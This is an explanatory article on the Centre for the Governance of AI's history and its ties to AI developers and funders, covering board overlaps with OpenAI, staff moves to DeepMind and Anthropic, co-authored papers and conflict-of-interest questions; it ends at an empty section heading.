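# The Centre for the Governance of AI and its ties to AI developers and funders

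## What is GovAI, and what ties are in question?

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a non-profit research institute that advises governments and AI companies on advanced artificial intelligence and trains people for careers in AI policy. It has offices in London and Washington, DC. It also has close links to the companies it studies. Its founder, Allan Dafoe, works at Google DeepMind. Its alumni have held jobs there and at OpenAI and Anthropic, and its researchers write papers with employees of these companies. Its largest donor has been Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. One view is that these links make GovAI's advice better informed, and so more useful to officials. Another, which is compatible with the first, is that GovAI has lost its independence because of them.

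### From Yale to London and Washington

Dafoe started the group at Yale University in 2016. The most impressive AI systems of the time could beat people at Go and some Atari games. Ben Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group and now GovAI's executive director, called them "more or less toys" in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The group moved to the University of Oxford, where it was called the Governance of AI Program. In 2018 it became a centre within the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied humanity's long-term prospects until it closed in 2024. Some accounts date the founding to the Oxford period. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* entry, for example, gives 2018.

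In 2021 GovAI left the university and became a non-profit. It did not yet have its own legal entity, so it used a fiscal sponsor, a charity that legally houses another project and handles its money. GovAI's relaunch announcement thanked the Centre for Effective Altruism for "temporary fiscal sponsorship", while its later reports name the sponsor as Effective Ventures. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) (2024) gave "Centre for Effective Altruism" as its own former name in its accounts. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and many of GovAI's early staff and donors came from it. After the relaunch, GovAI worked in the same Oxford building as the Centre for Effective Altruism.

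The temporary arrangement lasted until 2024. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), GovAI then set up a US charity with a UK subsidiary and took over the operations that Effective Ventures had run for it. Its advisory board became a formal board of directors, which governs the organisation rather than only advising it. Calling GovAI "independent" can therefore mean independent of Oxford (from 2021) or of any host (from 2024). In April 2025 the UK office moved from Oxford to King's Cross in central London, partly to be closer to policymakers.

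In November 2026, GovAI (2026) announced that its planned Washington office was open, with a US policy research team of five that it hopes to expand to "dozens". The leadership also changed that year. GovAI's *Team* page in late November lists John Halstead as director of research and Markus Anderljung, who began the year as director of policy and research, as principal researcher. Katherine Gilmore heads operations, and Abraham Rowe, the previous director of operations, is no longer listed. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who was on the board in the annual report for 2025, is no longer listed as a director. The four remaining directors are Jeffrey Ding, Tasha McCauley, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Helen Toner.

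### Research, advice and training

GovAI says it does research to inform people who make decisions about AI, and runs programmes that train people to make or inform such decisions.

GovAI's research covers a wide range of topics. In 2023 its researchers asked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what the leading AI companies should do for safety, and found high agreement on many of them. In December 2025 Luca Righetti published a model of bioterrorism risk. He estimated that if AI raised the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Another 2025 report compared the cost of building a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and in the United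 States.

Besides publishing papers, GovAI advises governments and companies directly. Its staff have answered US agencies' requests for comment, worked on loan inside the UK's technology ministry, and given AI companies feedback on their safety policies. It also prepares some analysis for particular people in government or the private sector. GovAI was already advising industry in its Oxford years, when the Center for the Governance of AI's *About us* page mentioned advice to "governments and industry leaders".

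GovAI's main training programme is the Seasonal Fellowship, in which newcomers spend three months on a supervised research project, attend seminars and meet people in the field. Research Scholars stay for a year. GovAI also runs a part-time policy course for people who already have jobs. Participants in the US version include staff from Congress and the executive branch. By GovAI's count, about 60% of fellows have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after the fellowship.

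The organisation has grown fast. These figures come from GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) and the next two reports. The staff numbers include people in visiting positions.

| Year | Full-time staff at year's end | Seasonal Fellows | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 20 | 24 | $3.9 million |
| 2024 | 30 | 36 | $6.07 million |
| 2025 | 40 | 81 | $11.9 million |

Garfinkel's introduction to the 2025 report gives the number of fellows that year as 74, while the chapter on training gives 81. Applications for the fellowship rose even faster, from 670 in 2023 to 18,000 in 2025. By late November 2026, the team page listed 60 people, though some may not be full-time.

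Who counts as part of GovAI is less clear. Besides the 60, the page lists 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows, who collaborate with GovAI but are usually employed and paid elsewhere, at universities, at think tanks, in government and, in several cases, at Google DeepMind. Even the "core research team" in the 2023 report included academics whom GovAI did not officially employ. Any count of "GovAI people" at AI companies therefore depends on whom it includes.

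### Why an adviser needs both access and distance

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, here mainly Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anderljung and 23 co-authors argued in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper whose abstract GovAI reprinted, that these models are hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and because it is difficult to stop people misusing a model once it is in use or to keep its capabilities from spreading. The paper treats industry self-regulation as an important first step, but holds that governments will also have to help create standards and make companies comply with them. Licences are among the options it considers.

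An official writing such a standard needs to know which tests a company runs before it releases a model, how long they take, what result would delay the release, and who can overrule the testers. Much of this information is held by the companies. Garfinkel similarly complains that decision-makers in general often lack basic facts, even about what current systems can do. Governments can also keep information secret. Tucker (August 2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the US had a new process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI, and that many of its details remained confidential.

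Access to developers can help an adviser assess their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which model capabilities a developer considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Many developers promised to write one at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and California, New York and the EU have since introduced legal requirements that affect how companies manage these risks. An adviser who has discussed drafts with the people who must apply them can tell a regulator which clauses change what a company does, while an outsider with only the published text has to guess.

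But the official also needs an adviser who will recommend things that developers dislike. A rule may require extra testing above some threshold of capability, and setting that threshold slightly lower could delay a product by months. If the adviser favours the companies here, the official may have no way to notice, because she went to the adviser for facts she lacked. When information is harder to get, an insider's advice is more useful but also harder for anyone else to check.

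A **conflict of interest** exists when a second role or a financial stake could sway someone's judgement, whether or not it does. A teacher who marks her own son's exam has a conflict of interest even if she marks it fairly. **Recusal** means stepping out of a decision because of such a conflict, as when a councillor leaves the room while the council votes on her brother's building permit. Recusal suits decisions made at a known time and place, but it is harder to apply to research, where people may choose a question or soften a conclusion over months of conversation.

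**Regulatory capture** is the process by which rules come to serve the industry they should restrain. For example, a city taxi board whose members mostly come from taxi firms might, over the years, make new licences so scarce that its main effect is to keep competitors out. This can happen without bribery, because the members may sincerely believe that the firms' view of the trade is correct. GovAI is not a regulator and cannot write such rules. The worry is that it could pass on the developers' view of the problem to officials who think it comes from an outsider.

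### Posts, papers, advice and money

The ties in question are posts that people hold at developers, papers that GovAI and developers write together, advice that GovAI gives to developers, and money. Each could affect research in a different way.

A job at an AI developer can affect a researcher differently depending on whether it is in the past, present or future. Former employees know how the developer operates and may have kept friendships and habits of thought from their time there. Current employees have an employer to consider. Researchers who hope to work there next have a motive to avoid offending a future employer, which their CVs don't show. That hope is realistic for people at GovAI, whose training programmes supply people to the whole field. GovAI says its 2025 fellows found work at places including Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), the UK's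 AI Security Institute and several think tanks.

Writing a paper jointly with a company's employee can affect what the paper says. Every co-author has to accept the final wording, so a sentence that one of them cannot sign will tend to be cut, and the company may want to read the draft before its employee's name goes on it. The result could be a paper whose claims are all sound but whose recommendations go no further than the least willing author would accept. The employee could just as well correct a mistake that outsiders would have published.

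GovAI's advice to developers creates a risk that accountants call self-review: a person who helped to prepare something is badly placed to judge it afterwards. In 2024 GovAI gave some developers feedback on their safety frameworks, and in the same year its researchers published a rubric for grading safety frameworks. Anyone who does both has a reason to grade leniently. An adviser whose access depends on a company's goodwill can also lose that access by being blunt in public.

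A donor can shape research without asking for a particular finding, by choosing which projects to fund and therefore which questions get staff. In its last three annual reports, GovAI names foundations, other philanthropic funders and individuals as donors, but no frontier developers. It also thanks some anonymous donors. Among the named donors, any financial tie to developers would therefore have to be indirect, through donors who hold a stake in an AI company.

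A tie of any of these kinds is a reason to examine someone's work, but evidence of bias has to come from the work itself. It would be some evidence of bias if GovAI's researchers never criticised developers, or did so much less than comparable researchers without the ties. They do sometimes criticise developers. In 2025, Sophie Williams and four GovAI colleagues published a paper raising concerns about company policies that allow weaker safeguards once a competitor has released a model. That paper is enough to rule out a blanket reluctance to criticise, but people with no ties might still have criticised developers more often or more harshly.

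Agreement is even harder to interpret. If GovAI and a developer's safety staff recommend the same rule, the tie between them may be the cause. But both may have held the view before they took their jobs, especially if they came from the same small movement, or both may have reached the correct conclusion from the same evidence. Ties could also discourage people from proposing certain papers, and published work wouldn't show that influence. The only way to look for it is to compare GovAI's choice of topics with the choices of researchers who don't depend on the same companies or donors.

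## Which GovAI people have held posts at AI developers?

At least eight people who founded, ran or did research for GovAI have also worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, as have some former fellows. Most of the eight held the two jobs one after the other, but Allan Dafoe, the founder, held both at the same time for about three years.

### Dafoe's two roles

In GovAI's *Annual Report 2020*, Dafoe signed as GovAI's director and as an associate professor at Oxford. That year he published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* with co-authors including Edward Hughes and Yoram Bachrach of DeepMind. DeepMind offered him a senior job in 2021.

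Oxford would not let Dafoe hold both posts. GovAI explained in a 2021 announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, that its status as an Oxford research centre depended on a dual appointment for Dafoe, so it decided to leave. It added that it had already been thinking about a non-profit to support people working on AI governance, that running one would involve much less administration, and that most of its members already worked outside Oxford. These reasons are believable, but GovAI left only after its director had an offer from a company it studied.

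In the history now on its website, GovAI writes that it left Oxford "in order to become an independent 501(c)(3) nonprofit", the US legal form for charities, and does not mention the offer. Someone who read only that account would not learn that leaving also allowed GovAI to keep a DeepMind employee in a senior role, which Oxford's rules had ruled out.

The first plan was for Dafoe to stay on as "a co-leader". A commenter under the announcement objected that a DeepMind employee would then help run an institute that studied how governments should regulate companies like DeepMind. By the relaunch, the plan had changed, and Ben Garfinkel led the organisation as acting director while Dafoe became president. GovAI said that as president he advised the organisation and collaborated on research. Neither announcement gives a reason for the change. Dafoe also joined a new advisory board. The other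 members, named in GovAI's review of 2021, were Ajeya Cotra, Tasha McCauley, Toby Ord and Helen Toner.

Dafoe no longer ran GovAI from day to day, and an advisory board has no legal control, but he may still have had a lot of influence as its founder. Garfinkel had belonged to his group since Yale. When Dafoe and Cotra left in 2024, GovAI thanked them for their "leadership" and for helping to shape the new organisation's direction. That may be partly courtesy, but it suggests their roles were more than honorary.

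Dafoe's work at DeepMind also covered the subject on which GovAI advised governments. At the relaunch he headed DeepMind's Long-Term AI Strategy and Governance Team. By May 2024 he was Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, and GovAI's team page now lists him as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance. This gave him a more direct conflict of interest than a DeepMind engineer would have had if she advised GovAI in her spare time.

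Dafoe's double role ended in 2024. GovAI's staff list from May of that year still showed him as president and head of the advisory board. GovAI reported that he and Cotra left the board later that year, when the formal board of directors took over. Cotra was a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest donor. GovAI did not say whether conflicts of interest were the reason for the departures.

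Dafoe remains an affiliate, and his profile page, GovAI's *Allan Dafoe*, features papers of his, including some from before he joined DeepMind. Affiliates have no part in governing GovAI, so his link is now much weaker than it was from 2021 to 2024. Work from those years therefore deserves more scrutiny than work from 2025 or 2026.

### The board and its overlap with OpenAI

The board has changed twice since 2021. GovAI vetted dozens of candidates before adding Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge.

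| Member | On GovAI's advisory board or board of directors | Post at a developer during that time |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | 2021 to 2024 | Employee of DeepMind |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2021 to 2024 | None listed (worked at Open Philanthropy) |
| Toby Ord | 2021 to 2026 | None listed |
| Helen Toner | since 2021 | Director of OpenAI until November 2023 |
| Tasha McCauley | since 2021 | Director of OpenAI until November 2023 |
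| Jeffrey Ding | since about the end of 2024 | None listed |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | since about the end of 2024 | None listed |

At the start of 2026, the UK subsidiary's board consisted of Ord and two GovAI employees. The US charity controls the subsidiary, so the directors in the table have final authority over both.

For roughly two years, three of GovAI's five advisers held formal positions at frontier developers. Dafoe was an employee. McCauley had joined OpenAI's board in 2018, and Toner joined it in September 2021. On 17 November 2023, McCauley, Toner and two other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit, and within days the company agreed to take Altman back. Toner and McCauley gave up their seats as part of that agreement. Both had left OpenAI before GovAI's own board became formal.

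A seat on that board was very different from a job at the company. OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a business. The directors' duty was to the non-profit's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and OpenAI had warned investors that this mission came before their profits. Its independent directors held no shares in the business. Employees answer to managers who set their pay and can dismiss them, but OpenAI's directors had authority over the chief executive and at one point dismissed him.

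A director can still have a conflict of interest. She knows things she may not repeat, shares responsibility for the company's record, and must keep working with its executives. In October 2023, for example, Toner and two colleagues at her main employer, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, published a paper that compared OpenAI's conduct unfavourably with Anthropic's. *The New York Times* reported the following month that Altman had complained to her about the paper and then tried to push her off the board.

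It was not a GovAI paper, and Toner published it despite her board seat. But the episode shows a developer's chief executive using a researcher's position at the company to put pressure on her over critical work. It is harder to argue that a board seat made Toner or McCauley favor the industry, because in May 2024 they wrote in *The Economist* that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves and that governments need to regulate them.

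Of the board members' ties to AI developers, Dafoe's is the most open to criticism, because he drew a salary from a developer throughout his time on the board. The two OpenAI directors, by contrast, were responsible for restraining the company, and they lost their seats after they tried to do so.

### Staff who moved

Seven other people with a role at GovAI have worked at one of the three main developers. The table draws mainly on biographies and departure notices that GovAI published in 2024 and 2026.

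| Person | Role at GovAI | Post at a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Helped to found and lead it | OpenAI, before she joined the UK AI Security Institute |
| Toby Shevlane | About to join as a research fellow at the relaunch | DeepMind by 2023; he now runs Mantic, a forecasting company |
| Joslyn Barnhart | Applied research lead at the relaunch | Google DeepMind, where she is a senior research scientist |
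| Anne le Roux | Head of operations, later of partnerships | Anthropic from early 2023, as chief of staff to its president |
| Emma Bluemke | Ran research management for about two years, until around early 2024 | Anthropic, to build new programmes |
| Sam Manning | Researcher on AI and labour since 2023 | Did research at OpenAI beforehand |
| Jonas Freund | Leads the work on risk management | Interned in DeepMind's public policy team beforehand |

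Freund's earlier papers carry the name Jonas Schuett, so a search under one name will miss part of his work.

Five of the seven went from GovAI to a developer, and only Manning and Freund moved the other way. The May 2024 staff list gives short biographies of 25 people, and only Manning's and Freund's mention earlier work at a frontier developer. Both work on central subjects. Manning studies how AI affects jobs, and Freund's team studies developers' safety frameworks, including that of the company where he was once an intern. An internship some years ago is a weak tie, and most specialists in a field this small probably have a similar one.

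A much larger share of the early team left for developers. At the relaunch, GovAI listed a core team of ten, including Dafoe, and said that Shevlane would soon join. At least four of these eleven people (Dafoe, Shevlane, Barnhart and le Roux) have worked at a developer. Another four (Garfinkel, Markus Anderljung, Noemi Dreksler and Robert Trager) were still on GovAI's team page in November 2026, and the remaining three were no longer listed. Eleven people is a tiny sample, and Dafoe was at DeepMind from the start, so this share is not a reliable guide to today's staff of about 60.

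At GovAI, Le Roux and Bluemke mostly ran operations, partnerships, hiring and the fellowships. Bluemke's name is on several papers, but neither of them decided what GovAI's researchers concluded. If their moves affected GovAI, it was probably through contacts. A researcher who wants to know how Anthropic handles some question now has two former colleagues to ask, but may also be a little more reluctant to embarrass them. The record of their moves doesn't show whether the help or the reluctance mattered more.

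GovAI reported Lennart Heim's departure along with theirs. Heim, an expert on the governance of computing power, had produced the most research of the three. He went to RAND, a large American research organisation that advises government. The other two core staff who left between early 2023 and spring 2024 joined the same developer.

Leung helped to build GovAI and worked for OpenAI. She is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The institute is one of GovAI's closest partners. The two have written papers together on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and in November 2024 they jointly ran a conference on developers' safety commitments. A year later Leung, the minister for AI and a Google DeepMind researcher spoke at an event in GovAI's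 London office, and a member of Anthropic's policy staff sat on the panel.

If a minister hears the same advice from GovAI and the Institute, it counts for somewhat less than two independent opinions when the people giving it trained together and have worked at the same companies. Leung's experience is presumably why the government wanted her, since someone who has worked inside OpenAI will know better than most officials what to ask the company. But officials who want a second opinion have to look further away for it.

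GovAI lends staff to public bodies. Anderljung went to the UK Cabinet Office in 2022, and others have since gone to the UK's technology ministry, the AI Security Institute and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does policy research. GovAI also advises AI developers, but none of its last three annual reports mentions lending them staff.

Some of GovAI's trainees have gone on to work at AI developers. In its report for 2023, GovAI named Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the places where former Seasonal Fellows had taken full-time jobs. In 2024 some fellows and at least one Research Scholar joined Google DeepMind, according to GovAI. In 2025 GovAI reported that Scholars had moved to Microsoft, the AI Security Institute and a British think tank. Claire Dennis, a former Scholar, works on AI governance at Microsoft, according to *Alumni outcomes* from ERA, a fellowship she did before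 GovAI's. Microsoft is not one of the three developers considered here, but it builds its own models and owns a large stake in OpenAI. A broader count might well include it, along with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

### How many people is that?

The affiliates are the easiest group to count because GovAI gives a current post for each. The 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows GovAI listed in late November 2026 divide as follows by main post.

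| Main post | People | Share of the 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Think tanks and policy non-profits | 10 | 38% |
| Universities and research institutes | 6 | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 15% |
| Government | 1 | 4% |
| Elsewhere (start-ups, a consultancy, a funder, the International AI Safety Report) | 5 | 19% |
| OpenAI or Anthropic | 0 | 0% |

The four at Google DeepMind are Dafoe, Barnhart, William Isaac and Andrew Trask. Isaac heads ethics research there, and Trask also leads a non-profit called OpenMined. Some of the sorting is a matter of judgement. For example, counting Trask under non-profits would lower DeepMind's share to 12%.

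The affiliate list is limited evidence of ties to developers. It shows no one at Anthropic because the two former members of GovAI's core staff who left for the company never became affiliates. The list also gives current posts but only some earlier ones. It includes Leung's former job at OpenAI but omits Shevlane's time at DeepMind and the several years that Cullen O'Keefe, now at the Institute for Law & AI, spent at OpenAI. Counting these three with the four at DeepMind, at least seven of the 26 affiliates work or have worked at a frontier developer. The page gives only job titles for the 60 people on the staff, so a reader has to look up each person's career separately.

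Former fellows and scholars are a much larger group, but the figures for them are less detailed. GovAI refers to "hundreds of alumni" and lists their employers by type. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The public bodies include the US Senate, the Department of War, the Department of Commerce and the EU AI Office. The list also includes seven think tanks, from RAND to the Heritage Foundation. GovAI does not say how many people went to each employer.

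A count of GovAI people who have held posts at AI developers would need a total for comparison. GovAI's reports give figures that add up to 153 Seasonal Fellows from 2022 to 2025, or 146 using the lower of the two figures for 2025. More than half of them took part in 2025. Many had only just finished when GovAI wrote its report for that year, so even a perfect count would mostly describe people in their first job after the programme. There have also been about 15 Research Scholars a year, and some people have been both fellow and scholar.

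The best outside attempt at a count is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had taken part in nine fellowships on AI safety and governance, 118 of them at GovAI. Clay estimated that about 80% still worked in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. In reply to a commenter, he said that about 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier developers, excluding those explicitly on safety teams.

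That figure covers all nine programmes, and the largest, MATS, trains mainly technical researchers. At the same rate, about five of the 118 GovAI fellows would have gone to developers, but there is no particular reason to think the rate applies to them. Clay described his results as quick and approximate, and he found only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. He also left out safety staff, which is an important omission here because someone with a background in policy research may be more likely to join a company's safety staff than the teams that build its products.

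Leaving out safety staff makes sense if the worry is that fellowships supply developers with people who make AI more powerful. It makes less sense if the worry is conflicts of interest, because a former fellow who writes Anthropic's safety policy has the same employer as one who sells its products, and she is more likely to be the person GovAI's researchers deal with.

GovAI could answer much of this question itself, because it said in its report for 2025 that it had built its first comprehensive database of what alumni did after its programmes. A year after their programme, roughly 60% of alumni were in longer-term AI governance roles, and most of the rest were in graduate education, temporary posts or other fields. The 60% would include both a civil servant who regulates Google and a policy manager who works for it. A breakdown by type of employer would add one line to the next report and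 be more useful to outsiders than the overall figure.

Even a complete list of names and employers would not show how long people stayed or what financial interest they kept. Developers often pay staff partly in shares or options, which people may keep when they leave. Of two researchers who each spent a year at OpenAI, one might have left with no shares and the other with shares worth more than she will ever earn at a think tank. A team page would list them the same way, although only the second gains when a rule raises OpenAI's value. Similarly, Freund's internship and Dafoe's years at DeepMind would each count as one person with a tie to DeepMind.

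The same gaps make it hard to say what happened in 2026. Ord left the board, and there were changes among the managers, but none of these is known to have involved a developer. GovAI took on 11 Research Scholars in the period covered by its 2025 report. By late November 2026, three were still on its staff and a fourth, Amelia Michael, had moved to a think tank and become an adjunct fellow. The other seven are no longer listed on the team page, as one would expect after a one-year post, and the page does not show where they went.

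## How much of GovAI's work is done with developers' staff?

Only a few of the papers on GovAI's lists have a confirmed author at a frontier developer, but they include some of its most prominent work. GovAI also advises developers privately and publishes very little about that advice.

### Who wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*?

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, lists affiliations for all 24 authors on its title page. Several had more than one, and in the table anyone who listed GovAI appears under GovAI.

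| Affiliation in July 2023 | Authors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | Joslyn Barnhart, Lewis Ho | 2 |
| Other AI companies | Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Sara Hooker (Cohere For AI) | 2 |
| A university, with a second role at OpenAI | Gillian Hadfield (Toronto), Yonadav Shavit (Harvard) | 2 |
| GovAI | Markus Anderljung, Anton Korinek, Jonas Schuett (now Freund), Robert Trager | 4 |
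| Other think tanks and non-profits | Jess Whittlestone, Duncan Cass-Beggs, Ben Chang, Tim Fist, Divya Siddarth | 5 |
| Other universities | Shahar Avin, Justin Bullock, Tantum Collins, Noam Kolt | 4 |
| A law firm | Alan Hayes, Kevin Wolf | 2 |

Five of the paper's 24 authors (21%) were employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Hadfield listed OpenAI last among her four affiliations, and Shavit worked on the paper while he was an independent contractor for OpenAI. Including those two brings the share to 29%, and including authors from Microsoft and Cohere For AI, Cohere's research arm, brings it to 38%. No author was from Anthropic.

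These percentages understate what OpenAI's staff did. Three of the paper's six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The title page credits Anderljung, Leung and O'Keefe with writing and research, and the other three lead authors with editing and detailed input. Leung and O'Keefe both worked at OpenAI. Some of the remaining 18 authors may have done little more than take part in a workshop on a draft. The two contacts for readers, Anderljung and Korinek, both had posts at GovAI.

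According to a note under the list of names, the group was so large that being an author "does not entail endorsement of all claims in the paper" or commit anyone's organisation. This weakens the worry that a company's employee will block any sentence she cannot endorse. For example, an author who disliked licences for frontier models, which might favour large firms, could stay on the paper without supporting them.

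But the note also makes the names less informative. An official who sees three OpenAI employees on a paper that calls for government intervention cannot tell which of them want licences, and cannot hold OpenAI to anything the paper proposes. The title page usefully shows who employed the authors, but not how much say the employers had, whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind reviewed the draft, or whether any author held shares in a developer.

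### Three other joint papers

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, argues that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and for any tendency to use those capabilities harmfully. Google DeepMind staff led the work. Thirteen of the paper's 21 authors (62%) were at frontier developers, with ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. Only Ben Garfinkel and Anderljung listed GovAI as an affiliation.

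The last author, Allan Dafoe, was GovAI's president at the time, but the paper lists only his post at Google DeepMind. The title page therefore shows two authors with roles at GovAI, when there were at least three. The main text does not state whether the authors or their employers endorse everything in it.

This paper shows most clearly what insiders can add. Shevlane and colleagues note that a developer's own researchers know more about how a model was built and have deeper access to it than outsiders usually get. The paper describes work then under way at Google DeepMind to test models for manipulation, including a game in which the model has to lead an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. It also gives practical advice about pausing training after a worrying test result. Developers should avoid promising customers or investors a release date, and should have other projects ready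 to use the idle chips, which an outsider might not have thought to suggest.

The authors asked quite a lot of their own employers: to delay or stop training when results were bad enough, to give outside researchers access, and to undergo audits that governments would require. They made these demands even though Google DeepMind led the work, but a group without developers' staff might have asked for more. The Alignment Research Center also had something at stake. One author, Paul Christiano, worked there, and its evaluations team had tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release. The paper describes that team's work and recommends that governments invest in outside evaluation.

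GovAI and OpenAI shared the lead more evenly on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its authors are listed roughly in order of contribution, with Girish Sastry of OpenAI first and Lennart Heim, then at GovAI, second. Five of the 19 authors were at OpenAI and four were at GovAI, and each organization had three of the eight primary authors.

The paper argues that governments can use AI chips to govern AI because chips are easier to detect, count and withhold than data or algorithms, and because a few companies dominate the supply chain. It discusses requiring developers to report how much computing power they use for training, limiting how many chips can work together, and allowing risky training only if several parties agree. Any of these measures could constrain OpenAI. Its staff would have known what a large training project involves and which details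 a company would want to hide from competitors. The paper does list leaks of commercial information among the risks of such rules. However, its introduction relies on published research and identifies no fact as coming from inside OpenAI, so it is hard to say how much inside knowledge went into the argument.

Sastry and colleagues include much the same disclaimer as the 2023 paper on regulation, and add that they differ considerably over which of the policies, if any, would be desirable. This addition is more helpful than a general disclaimer because it warns officials that the policies are options some of the authors may oppose. GovAI described the paper less carefully in its report for 2024, where it wrote that a roundtable with the think tank Chatham House followed "GovAI's publication" of this paper and another. It did not mention there that the first author worked at OpenAI.

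The third case began entirely outside GovAI. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) estimated how much of Americans' work language models could affect. Both people and GPT-4 rated 19,265 tasks from a US government database of occupations on whether a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time each task takes. The researchers found that about 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half.

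"GPTs are GPTs" first came out in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. Three of its four authors, including Sam Manning, listed OpenAI as an affiliation. The fourth, Daniel Rock, was at the University of Pennsylvania. In a footnote, they write that they were strongly motivated by what they had seen of GPT-4 and of products under development with OpenAI's launch partners. Few outsiders could have seen either so early.

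This early view mattered because the results depend heavily on what software one expects. According to GovAI's summary of the published version of *GPTs are GPTs*, a language model with a simple interface could affect more than half the tasks in only 1.8% of jobs. With existing and likely future software, the figure rises to just over 46%. People at OpenAI were unusually well placed to judge which software was likely, but OpenAI also sells the models that such software runs on.

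OpenAI's own model, GPT-4, was also one of the raters. On average, it scored occupations only slightly higher than the human raters did (0.33 against 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the gap was much wider at the top of the scale. On the broadest measure, GPT-4 rated 86 occupations as fully exposed, compared with 15 for the human raters. Eloundou and colleagues print both sets of ratings, so a reader who distrusts the model can use the human ones.

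Manning joined GovAI later in 2023. When Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, wrote about the study, it described him as a GovAI researcher and two of his co-authors, Tyna Eloundou and Pamela Mishkin, as OpenAI staff. GovAI lists the study among its publications for 2024, but the list does not show that Manning started the work at OpenAI.

In 2025 the same four and Benjamin Labaschin extended the method to companies. *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms* (Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues, 2025) combined the earlier scores for occupations with Revelio Labs data on how many people each company employs in each occupation. According to GovAI, the average US company has 17% of its workforce's tasks directly exposed to language models, and 47% if it builds them partly into its software. OpenAI's staff had less of an advantage this time, since nobody needed a job there to get either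 dataset. The collaboration seems to have continued because the authors already worked well together and had a method to extend.

The four main papers compare as follows. The figures for developers cover only Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and leave out Hadfield and Shavit.

| Paper | Authors | At a frontier developer | Listing GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, on regulation | 24 | 5 (21%) | 4 |
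| Shevlane and colleagues, on testing models | 21 | 13 (62%) | 2 |
| Sastry and colleagues, on computing power | 19 | 5 (26%) | 4 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, on jobs (2023 version) | 4 | 3 (75%) | 0 |

### How common are joint papers?

GovAI's annual reports list its publications but not the authors' employers. In the count below, a paper is joint if at least one author was an employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to the paper or another document from around the same time. Former employees, contractors and people thanked in the acknowledgements do not count. The totals include papers, reports and working papers, but not blog posts, opinion articles or responses to government consultations.

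| Period of GovAI's list | Papers | Confirmed joint papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to March 2024 | 37 | 5 | 14% |
| 2024 | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| 2025 | 28 | 1 | 4% |

The five papers in the first row are those on regulation, testing and computing power, one led by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind on international institutions, and the proceedings of a workshop led by Sarah Shoker of OpenAI. The 2024 row includes the paper on computing power again, because GovAI lists it in both reports. It also includes *GPTs are GPTs* and a paper Barnhart co-wrote on reporting by developers. The one paper for 2025 is the extension to companies, which is included on the assumption that Eloundou or Mishkin still worked at OpenAI.

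All three numbers are minimums. For six of the 28 papers in 2025, GovAI names only some of the authors. One of these, on the risks of many AI systems interacting, has 44 authors, and GovAI names nine. Another paper, on infrastructure for AI agents, would count if Nitarshan Rajkumar, who was at Anthropic by November 2025, had already joined when it came out that January.

The apparent decline is therefore weak evidence of a real one. The difference is four papers, the first list covers 15 months, and a few unnamed co-authors could reverse it. A real decline would not be surprising, since GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 people in 2025 and could do more without partners. At least seven of that year's papers have only GovAI authors, counting Toby Ord, who was then on its board. One of the seven criticised company policies of weakening safeguards after a competitor's release.

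Counting joint papers also understates their importance. Each annual report describes a few pieces of research at greater length. One of the three in the report for 2023 was a joint paper, as were one of six in 2024 and one of five in 2025. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), the entry for *Frontier AI Regulation* names all 24 authors but none of their employers. The paper on testing models appears under "Toby Shevlane et al.", with no mention of Google DeepMind. The papers' title pages list these affiliations, but an official or donor who relied on the annual report would miss them.

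### Advice without a byline

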